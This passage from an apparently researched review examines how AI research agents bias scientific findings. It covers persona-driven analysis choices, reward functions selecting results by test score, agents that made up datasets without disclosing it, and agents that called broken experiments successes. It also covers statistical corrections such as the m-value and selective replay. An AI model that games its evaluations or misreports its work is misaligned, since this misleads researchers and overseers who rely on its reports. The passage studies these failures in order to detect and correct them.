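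Someone who knows the alternatives can predict the conclusion from the analytic choices. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from a specification's description whether its estimate would be positive. Given one positive and one negative specification, the program ranked the positive one higher 92 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees a single summary doesn't know which way each choice leans. To address this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among the analyses that agents could have reported.

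### Two studies that found smaller effects

Other researchers have found agents harder to influence. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether coding agents p-hack, which means trying or adjusting analyses until one gives a significant or wanted result. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), Asher and colleagues gave two agents four published political-science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. They varied the framing of the research and the pressure for significance. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. Miao and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a directional framing alone produces only modest shifts.

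*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) allows a closer comparison because it used the same immigration surveys. The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They then repeated the runs with an opening sentence telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws.

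The belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations of support, which is slightly away from the stated belief. Human teams differed more in the same comparison. Those who favoured tougher immigration laws averaged −0.013, and those in the middle averaged −0.001. The number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

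Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief reorganised the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, while Codex more often added fixed effects for country and year. But no single choice changed by a statistically detectable amount, and the changes in one agent were not correlated with those in the other. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern, so the evidence that the belief affected the methods is much weaker than the evidence that it did not affect the estimates.

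Some explicit requests for a favourable result moved agents' conclusions much further in both studies.

### What in the designs could explain the difference

The two immigration experiments differ in many ways besides the wording of the belief.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | Revised after each round of results | Written before any analysis |
| Stated belief | Repeated every round | Stated once |
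| Instruction about results | Vary the choices, then select one finding | "Do not tune results" |
| Earlier evidence | None mentioned | A previous study found no general effect |
| Estimate compared | The one each agent selected | The average of all models in a run |
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and a default prompt |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 as a check | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

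The timing of the plan is probably the most important difference. Miao and colleagues' agents showed almost no gap in their first round, before they had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote their plans at that same stage and then had to carry them out as written. If this explanation is right, the two studies are consistent, and a belief has little influence on an agent's initial choices but a growing influence once the agent can see what each choice yields. The plans weren't completely binding, though, because under the default prompt Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, which gave it some opportunity to adjust its choices after seeing results.

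The measured effect of a stated belief also depends on which estimate is used. Averaging every model in a run leaves out the agent's choice of a preferred model, and in Miao and colleagues' experiment that choice widened the gap on all four questions. Alizadeh and colleagues counted final verdicts, which would reflect such a choice, and Claude Code's count rose from 2 to 5, in the direction of the belief. With only 20 runs per prompt, they could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

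Comparing one belief with a default prompt also gives a smaller contrast than comparing two opposing beliefs. If opposing beliefs shift estimates equally in opposite directions, either one alone will show only half the gap. An anti-immigration belief may shift them even less, because 71 per cent of the estimates in Miao and colleagues' pool were already negative. But the smaller contrast can't explain why human teams differed more than the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison of anti-immigration and neutral views. Telling the agents about an earlier null result might explain part of this, since it gave them a second expectation to weigh against the first, although the human teams had worked from the same earlier study.

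The models are another possible cause, since Alizadeh and colleagues used newer and stronger ones, which may better resist a stated belief. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), however, the more accurate models were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under directional pressure. The paper hypothesizes that models that can identify alternative analyses and pick up cues from context have more ways to accommodate what the user seems to want. The problem may therefore not disappear as models improve.

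The number of analytical choices that the data allow may matter most in explaining Asher and colleagues' results. They found that when pressure did inflate an agent's estimates, it inflated them more in studies whose design left more of these choices open. A belief has little room to change the result when a design permits only a few sensible analyses, but the immigration surveys permit many, with six outcomes, several measures of immigration, dozens of countries and five survey waves.

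None of these explanations has been tested directly, because the two immigration studies differ in all these features at once. The most informative experiment would repeat Miao and colleagues' procedure but make each agent fix its plan before the first round. If the gap disappeared, the repeated revisions would be the cause. If it remained, the reminders of the persona or the final selection would be more likely causes. Many discovery systems already resemble the riskier of the two designs, since they read their results, revise their approach and then choose what to report.

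### Changed facts and changed tone

In all of these experiments, the agent both chose the analysis and described it. A user's wishes might also affect how a model describes statistics that someone else has calculated. Researchers would call either effect sycophancy, but they use that word loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the word has covered agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding corrective feedback. In September 2026, Balani and Panda therefore measured changes in the facts of a statistical report separately from changes in its tone.

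In one experiment, an unnamed language model received one of four finished summaries of results. The first showed a genuine effect. The second showed an apparent effect caused by a confound, the length of the responses being measured. The third showed no effect in a sample of 120, which was large enough to be informative. The fourth also showed no effect, but its sample of 24 was too small to tell whether the effect was absent or had just gone undetected.

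Each summary came with one of four requests: a neutral description, complete honesty, the harshest possible criticism, or the strongest positive case the evidence allowed. There were 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total. A second language model compared every response with the correct interpretation and marked whether the conclusion was wrong and whether the tone was too positive or too negative. The table gives the percentage of responses with a wrong conclusion, followed by the percentage with the wrong tone.

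| Data | Neutral | Honesty | Harsh criticism | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Confounded effect | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| No effect, large sample | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| No effect, small sample | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

Tone changed far more often than conclusions did. By the percentages in the table, about two thirds of the factual changes (59 of 88) came from harsh criticism of the genuine effect and the positive case for the small sample. Balani and Panda write that these two combinations account for nearly all the changes, but most of the others came from harsh criticism of the small sample. Asking for criticism therefore led to wrong conclusions in most responses on two of the four datasets, and in 2 of 30 on a third, the large sample with no effect.

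When asked for harsh criticism, the model largely provided it. It doubted the real effect because of the sample size, or because the effects were so similar across tasks. A good reviewer might raise either point, but the prompt had told the model to look only for weaknesses and give no benefit of the doubt. This matters for discovery systems because many include a critic, an agent that looks for faults in the other agents' work, and a critic with one-sided instructions may reject true findings as readily as false ones.

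When asked for a positive case, the model usually didn't supply one. With the small sample, it mostly declined to claim an effect and mentioned how few cases there were. But it then called the result a clean or credible null, which 24 cases can't establish. That is a factual error, but hardly sycophancy, since the user had hoped for an effect. In a separate check, the judging model rated only 5 of the 480 responses as more favourable than the data warranted. Most of the changes in tone on the large null sample were therefore probably blunt denials rather than enthusiasm.

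Asking for honesty did not improve on the neutral request. The model used fewer hedging words on all four datasets, and with the small sample it reached a wrong conclusion four times in 30, compared with once in 30 for the neutral request. The difference in wrong conclusions could easily be chance, but an honest account of a small study needs some hedging, so a prompt that discourages it may do harm.

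The confounded data produced no factual changes under any request, which Balani and Panda take as a sign that a visible confound protects against pressure. Their evidence is a single summary, repeated 120 times. The results in that summary were already flagged as failing a robustness check, so the model may only have had to repeat the flag. An agent with raw data would have to discover the confound itself.

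The labels also need some caution. Balani and Panda do not report comparing the judging model's labels with human readers' labels. They also define a change of tone as one that leaves the conclusion correct, yet the judge applied both labels to nearly every response in two of the combinations. The clearest evidence that tone can change on its own comes from the combinations where the conclusion stayed correct throughout, such as harsh criticism of the confounded effect.

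## Rewards and records that favour positive results

Miao and colleagues gave each agent an opinion before it saw any data. A system can also be biased towards positive results when nobody has stated an opinion, because its selection rule, the scores it receives or the literature it learned from may favour them.

### One report from many tests

Suppose an agent tests 20 effects, none of which exists, at the 5 per cent level. Each test then has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, a significant result where there is no effect. If the tests are independent,

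P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

An agent that reports only its significant results will therefore report a discovery in 64 per cent of such projects. Even if each test is sound, the report is misleading because it omits the non-significant results.

An agent usually runs its tests on the same data, so the tests are rarely independent. If the 20 test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 42 per cent. It is roughly 15 per cent at a correlation of 0.9, and 5 per cent if all 20 tests are the same test. Negative dependence raises the chance slightly. A test for an increase and a test for a decrease can't both give a false positive on the same estimate, so the chance that one of them does is 10 per cent, compared with 9.75 per cent for at least one false positive in two independent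 tests.

Correlation between tests makes false positives come in bunches, though the average is still one per 20 tests. Projects with at least one false positive have 1.6 on average if the tests are independent, 2.4 if the correlation is 0.5, and more than six if it is 0.9. An agent could present such a bunch as several checks that confirm each other, when they all pick up the same chance pattern in the data. A reader can't correct for multiple testing without knowing what else the agent tried.

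### How two systems choose a result

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two automated discovery systems select results in this way. Agent Laboratory comes from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and AI Scientist v2 from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both take a machine-learning task, write and run the code, and produce a paper. Both systems date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers had to replace the retired Claude model that wrote AI Scientist v2's code with OpenAI's o3-mini.

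Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set, used once at the end, for estimating how well the chosen version will do on new cases. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score is too high on average, because versions with lucky scores are more likely to be chosen. Suppose five versions are each right 70 per cent of the time. If each is tested on its own 100 cases, the best of the five scores will be about 5 percentage points too high on average. With 10,000 cases each, the excess is about half a point. The excess is smaller if the versions share a test set, because they then share some of their luck.

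Both systems have a reward function, a step that picks which finished experiment to develop further or report, and that has access to the test scores. To find out whether those scores influence the choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects for each system and took five candidate experiments from each project's log. In the normal sets, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. In the manipulated sets, the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each reward function chose ten times from every set, or 200 times per condition. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each candidate.

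| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, manipulated | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate from a normal set, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, and it still preferred the top candidate. A reward function that ignored test scores would have produced the same choices in both conditions.

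Passing over the top candidate in a manipulated set is defensible, since a model that does well in training and badly on the test may have memorised its training data. Choosing the bottom one is harder to defend, because a test score far above the training score usually results from luck or a mistake. The experiment shows that test scores drive the choice, but it doesn't show how much selecting by test score inflates the results of an ordinary project, where the three scores mostly agree.

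The systems had instructions to compare their model with the best earlier score and "demonstrate improvements". These instructions called for a positive result, even though nobody had given the systems a hypothesis to favour.

### Easy datasets, impossible scores and missing metrics

Luo and colleagues tested for three other failures: choosing easy datasets, using test data during training, and reporting only flattering metrics. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the models' training data. A system had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

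In the test for the first failure, a system had to pick four of 20 datasets. Each dataset had a random code for a name and was listed with the best earlier score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty, in 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the earlier scores, that share fell to 18 per cent, about what an even spread would give.

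The scores therefore made AI Scientist v2 more likely to choose easy datasets, but it is less clear why. A high earlier score on a dataset suggests that a new method will also score well, but it leaves less room for improvement. The prompt also asked the system to justify its choice by how well the datasets suited its "algorithm's strengths", which comes close to asking it to pick favourable ones.

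To catch the use of test data in training, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random without telling the systems. A model that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80 or 70 per cent on the test set, so a much higher score means something is wrong. Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one percentage point, after testing on only part of the data. AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100 per cent in four runs.

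In the four runs with impossible scores and one other, AI Scientist v2 had used a sample of the supplied data or made up a dataset, and sometimes did not mention this in its papers. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run. It recorded faster training as the reason in its log but did not disclose the made-up dataset in the paper. Neither system had trained on the test data, which was the cause the researchers were looking for. In a later conference talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems did peek at test data, which contradicts the paper she co-wrote.

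To test for the third failure, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test labels that lowered one more than the other. When the prompt listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. When the prompt listed the colour-based measure first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it reported neither and substituted a measure of its own. The researchers found no evidence that either system chose measures to make its results look better. Arbitrary choices can still mislead readers, but they don't push results in one direction as selection by test score does.

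### What the paper leaves out

A finished paper seldom shows how its results were selected. To measure how much the logs and code help a reviewer, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four failures, half with the failure and half without. When a failure was too rare, they inserted it by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test set and editing the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for one failure at a time, first with the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

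| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four failures | 51% | 74% |
| Failures detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Selection by test score detected | 32% | 67% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Part of the improvement comes from the study's design, since a fault inserted into code and logs may leave no sign in the paper. The figures for selection by test score may be too low, because the printed prompt for that failure ends with a question about data leakage, apparently a copying mistake.

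Even with the full record, the reviewer flagged three in ten sound projects. If one project in ten had a failure, the reviewer would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, 27 of them wrongly. Such a reviewer could choose which projects a person should examine, but too many of its flags are wrong for it to reject papers on its own. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper from an automated system.

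### The developers' replies and newer agents

Sakana AI did not answer Undark's request for comment for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Individual developers replied after Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* relays their comments from *Science*. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said current systems carry many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on AI Scientist v2, said its developers do not advocate publishing its output as is.

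Those are reasonable conditions for using a research prototype, but oversight at every stage requires reading logs and code. A user who reads only the final paper may do no better than the language-model reviewer did. According to NDTV, Shah's team needed "a lot of sleuthing" to find the problems.

Reports on newer agents are mixed. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project, co-led by Schmidgall, in which agents published studies on a shared server and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Their code was public and a ledger linked reported numbers to output files, which made errors easier to find. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI, and only three of nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity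 review, according to *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026). "Integrity defects" is a broad label, so the count alone doesn't show how many involved a preference for positive results.

### Scores that reward the expected answer

The reward functions in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 favour good performance. A benchmark's marking scheme can favour a particular conclusion, because it compares each response with an answer key. Zhang and Li used edited data files to distinguish agents that follow the evidence from those that don't, and they used the same runs to test the marking.

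They paired runs that had followed the reversed data with runs that had not, and scored both against the original answer key, as would happen if a benchmark's data were edited without updating its key. The run that followed the data scored lower in nearly nine of ten pairs, counting each tie as half a win. It always scored zero because its answer no longer matched the key, so it could at best tie with a run that had switched to some third answer.

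This outcome in the benchmark score follows from keeping the old key, but something similar can happen without any editing. Zhang and Li excluded four BAISBench questions because the original data did not support the key. On those questions, an agent that read the data correctly could score lower than one that remembered the published answer. Using such scores as a training reward would teach the model to prefer the remembered answer.

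Having a judge read the analysis could in principle improve on the benchmark's own score, but it made little difference when Zhang and Li tried it. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the question, the key, a shortened trace and the final answer, and asked them to grade each run. A run that followed the reversed data had a 12 per cent chance of outscoring one that didn't with the Claude judge, 10 per cent with the GPT judge and 11 per cent with the benchmark's own score.

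Individual grades show what the judges rewarded. In one question, the researchers had deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the gene was missing and gave the expected option, calling its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation" that drew partly on prior knowledge. The answer received full marks on the benchmark and 6 out of 10 from the Claude judge.

The researchers then told the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support, even if it matched the key. This raised the chance that the run that followed the data would score higher to 83 per cent with the Claude judge and 73 per cent with the GPT judge. The TMPRSS2 answer's score dropped from 6 to 2. Neither judge became much more sensitive to harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells. But both still gave some credit to answers whose evidence the researchers had withdrawn,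 and nobody has compared the judges' grades with human experts' grades.

A strict answer key can also hide good use of evidence. In a problem about how strongly DNA forms loops in two groups of samples, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference as 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the groups, its estimate correctly changed sign, to −1.87. Both estimates were outside the permitted margin of error, so the agent scored zero both times, as it would have if it had ignored the swap.

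### A literature short of null results

The published literature, the source of many benchmark keys, has a bias of its own. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that it distorts any system trained on it or searching it, because researchers publish too few null results, meaning studies that found no effect. The paper defines a null result gap for a field:

Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true or replicates | published)

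The first term is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful. The second is the share that are true or that hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Δ is also the share of published hypotheses wrongly presented as successes minus the share wrongly presented as failures, so errors in the two directions cancel out.

Chauhan puts the gap for psychology at about 0.56, from 0.92 − 0.36. The 0.36 was measured by a large collaboration that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated about 36 per cent of them. The 0.92 is Chauhan's assumption for the share of the literature that presents its hypothesis as successful. The estimates for drug discovery (about 0.60) and cancer biology (about 0.35) are rougher. They draw on replication projects, but the paper doesn't give the two terms separately. Both also rest largely on preclinical cancer research, so the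 difference between them reflects the method's uncertainty as much as any difference between the fields. Chauhan calls all three order-of-magnitude estimates and chose the fields because their replication records are unusually well documented.

A replication can fail even when the hypothesis is true. If every published hypothesis were true and each replication had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a fifth of the replications would still fail. If 92 per cent of the hypotheses were presented as successful, the gap between that share and the replication rate would be 12 percentage points, even though none of the hypotheses was false.

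The definition does show how publishing null results would help. If 92 of 100 published hypotheses are presented as successful and 36 hold up, the gap is 0.56. Adding 100 accurate null results about other hypotheses halves it to 0.28 (92/200 − 36/200). The false claims remain, but a system that learns from the larger collection gets a better idea of how often hypotheses fail.

Chauhan argues that an automated system enlarges the gap in three stages. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, the model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer favours fluent and novel claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18.

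The multipliers are assumptions loosely based on research about publishing, summaries and automated judges, and nobody measured them in a discovery system. The model also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so no stage can reduce the gap. Part of the argument for the first multiplier is that strong results are more likely to be published, which the gap already reflects. Chauhan accepts that the figures are first-order estimates but maintains the qualitative claim that small biases in the same direction compound.

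Many early experiments supported ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, but in 2016 a large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. A system asked to suggest ways of improving self-control could find the early papers, miss the replication and propose a programme based on ego depletion. An automated reviewer might then reward the proposal for its many citations, which would all be real and could all be accurately summarised.

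This case is hypothetical, but there is evidence that models overlook corrections to the record. Chauhan cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned these problems. Newer systems that can search for retractions may do better than this small model. Researchers could test the main argument directly by giving the same system two collections of papers, one with the null results and one without, and comparing the hypotheses it proposes. Chauhan recommends experiments of this kind but has not run them.

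### Broken experiments reported as successes

Some agents have reported success when an experiment had plainly malfunctioned. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from conception to publication, using six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code to write the programs and the papers. The agents described uninformative outputs as "successful hypothesis validation". One was a mean absolute error of exactly zero, which would mean that every prediction was perfect but with real data almost always indicates a bug, such as comparing a file with itself. Another was a dummy reward signal, a placeholder that does not measure performance. Drafts also made claims such as "first ever comprehensive assessment" when the results were statistically invalid.

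The report suggests that training from human feedback may be responsible, because it rewards models for being agreeable and helpful but not for scientific scepticism. This is a conjecture, since the report does not compare models with and without such training.

Ignorance could explain some of the same behaviour, because an agent that doesn't know what a plausible error looks like will accept an absurdly good result even if it has no preference for success. If training had made agents favour positive results, they should accept absurdly good results and question absurdly bad ones. In one of the four attempts, an agent went ahead with its hypothesis test although its baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95 per cent below established results. A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, so this case fits either explanation.

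The one attempt that led to a published paper had a mainly negative result. The agents were testing whether inconsistent answers from a model reveal attempts to trick it into breaking its safety rules. The method failed, and the system went on to investigate why. A conference for research written by AI accepted the paper. The agents could therefore report a failure, although the team had stepped in during the writing to tone down overoptimistic claims.

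The report's evidence is thin because it covers only four ideas in three areas of machine learning, and the team observed the failures but did not count how often they occurred. The report recommends checking each stage against raw data and logs instead of relying on a model's interpretation of them. If the error is exactly zero, a few lines of code could stop the run before any model describes the result.

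## Correcting for the search among many analyses

A p-value of 0.02 is hard to judge because it looks the same whether an agent ran one analysis or picked the best of a hundred. Three methods from 2026 address this problem. The m-value compares a result with the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. Selective replay reruns the agent on parts of the data to measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the result. In the third method, researchers register their whole procedure before the release of the language model that will carry it out.

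### What selection does to a p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, over repeated samples analysed in the same way. When the analysis is fixed in advance and there is no effect, p is at or below 0.05 in 5 per cent of samples. This no longer holds if the analyst would have reported a different analysis had the data come out differently.

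Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give a small example. An agent can report analysis A or analysis B, and A tests for an effect that doesn't exist. The agent reports A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value, so a low p-value makes A more likely to appear. Averaged over all samples, it reports A half the time. Among the samples where it does,

P(p ≤ u | A reported) = 2u − u²

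At u = 0.05 this is 9.75 per cent, almost twice the nominal rate. The agent ran a correct test, described it accurately and had only one alternative analysis. The error rate rises even if the agent did not intend to favour significant results.

Real agents can distort the false-positive rate much more. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of its nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54 per cent of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 per cent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 per cent. The prompt partly invited this. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data that also had no effects, only 4 to 6 per cent of the results were significant. The tests were therefore sound,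 and nearly all of Luna's false positives came from how it chose among them.

The usual correction for multiple testing becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni method, for example, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Agents often apply such corrections unprompted, but they count only the tests they ran. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset, including those it would have tried only if the data had looked different. In a study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. When it was rerun on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and roughly a quarter to a third of the reruns chose an analysis outside the original 26, so even the correction for 26 tests covered too few analyses to be valid.

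The agents also tend not to report their corrections prominently. In the simulated trials, they never returned the corrected p-value with their main finding. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25 per cent of reports with a significant finding included the corrected value in their opening.

### From specification curves to the m-value

Multiverse analysis, which predates AI agents, partly addresses this problem. Researchers run every reasonable combination of analytic choices and report all the results. A specification curve plots these results from lowest to highest, with the choices that produced each one marked below it. If the whole curve is on one side of zero, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on those choices. Otherwise, readers can see which choices lead to positive results and which lead to negative ones.

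But the curve covers only the combinations that someone thought to list. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adds that a researcher who wants a particular answer can also choose which robustness checks to run and report.

Miao and colleagues use agents to produce the list. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, whereas their Agentic Bootstrap draws new analyses and keeps the data fixed:

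1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents play each persona, and the system logs every specification they try, whether or not they would have reported it.
3. Every specification goes through the same repair and review as the final reports in the persona experiments, and those that fail drop out.
4. The remaining results form a reference distribution.

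For the question of immigration and welfare support, 60 agents produced roughly 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained. The m-value, short for "multiverse value", gives the position of a reported result in this distribution. Let D be the observed data, A an analysis drawn at random from the reference distribution, T(D, A) its result and t₀ the reported result. Then

m = 2 · min{ P[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], P[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

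If 66 of the 4,392 specifications lie at or beyond the reported result in the nearer tail, m is 2 × 66/4,392, or about 0.03. The factor of two puts m on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1.

Miao and colleagues prove that if somebody picks the reported analysis at random from the reference distribution, m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5 per cent of cases. A small m therefore suggests that the analysis was not picked at random, but doesn't show why it was picked.

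The estimate is also less precise than it would be with 4,392 independent specifications, because each agent adjusts its earlier specifications and many of them are near-duplicates. For an m of 0.03, the standard error would be about 0.004 if all the specifications were independent. In the worst case, with only 60 independent results, it would be about 0.03, as large as m itself. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

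### Human analyses in the tails

Miao and colleagues used the Z-statistic as the result and calculated m for 897 analyses that 42 human teams had reported on the immigration question. Of these analyses, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8 per cent had one below 0.01, compared with the 5 and 1 per cent expected from random picks. Among statistically significant results, 40 per cent of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17 per cent of the agents' analyses.

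One team that expected immigration to reduce welfare support reported a Z of −12.2, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. The result's m-value was 0.03. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' results ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses supported anything from a strong negative effect to a significant positive one. In effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so readers who saw only one analysis and its interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

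Miao and colleagues consider the excess of extreme human results consistent with substantial selective reporting. Differences in method could explain part of it. About 20 per cent of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent did. The agents' statistical inference had also been corrected. Everyone surveyed in one country in one year shares the same immigration figure, and an analysis that treats these people as independent makes the standard error too small and Z too large. Human teams that did this would appear in the tails even if they had reported the first analysis they ran.

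The reference distribution cost about $100 in model use and can be reused for any number of claims about the same question and data. To check whether it depended on the agent, Miao and colleagues built a second one with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 and were on the same side of 0.05 in 93 per cent of cases.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A more extreme result always has a smaller m, so every reference distribution gives the same ranking for results on the same side of the centre. The 93 per cent agreement is better evidence, though two systems that each flagged 13.5 per cent of the analyses at random would agree 77 per cent of the time.

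### When the m-value misleads

An m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a persona with more extreme views could make an unusual result look ordinary. Suppose such a persona adds 600 specifications to the 4,392, and 100 of the new ones lie beyond the reported result. Then m rises from 0.03 to 2 × 166/4,992, or about 0.07, although neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. The distribution also counts every logged specification equally, so ten small variations on one regression have ten times the weight of a single careful alternative.

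Miao and colleagues accept that the m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated reference distribution, and they ask researchers to fix and report the agents, personas and prompts. This makes the m-value interpretable, but it may still change as models change. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment and again found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap disappeared, and no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. It is good news that stated beliefs had less influence on the newer agents, but this complicates the m-value, because the personas were supposed to explore analyses that a neutral agent would neglect. If newer agents ignore their personas, the reference distribution may narrow, and the same human result may look more extreme.

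A typical result can also be wrong. Suppose a hundred agents analyse the tank data, and all but one use only readings taken within 50 centimetres of the lamp. Nearly all the fits will give an exponent close to 2. A report of the plain inverse-square law will have an m-value near 1, and a report from the one agent that included the reading at 5 metres and found absorption will have a very small one. The reviewer removes analyses with errors it recognises, but it can't catch an error that it and the agents all overlook. A small m is therefore a reason to check why an analysis differs from the others, and sometimes it differs because it is better.

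### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues keep the agent and its prompt fixed and change the data. They use the fact that a researcher can restart an agent from the same state as often as needed, which is impossible with a human analyst. Suppose that an agent has explored a dataset and reported an analysis with p-value u. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Save the agent's final code, and ask the agent to state its statistical model and its null hypothesis, the claim of no effect that the test could reject.
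2. Draw random subsamples of the data without repeating any row, and run the saved code on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the code gives a p-value of u or less, and an unfavourable group, where it gives a higher one.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

Write a₁ for the share of reruns that choose the same analysis in the favourable group and a₀ for the share in the unfavourable group. Then

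corrected p = u · a₁ / [u · a₁ + (1 − u) · a₀]

This formula is Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of u or less with probability u. The numerator is the probability that the analysis gives such a p-value and the agent chooses it, and the denominator is the probability that the agent chooses it whatever the p-value. If the result doesn't influence the choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. In the example with analyses A and B, the corrected value is 2u − u², so an uncorrected p of 0.05 becomes 0.0975.

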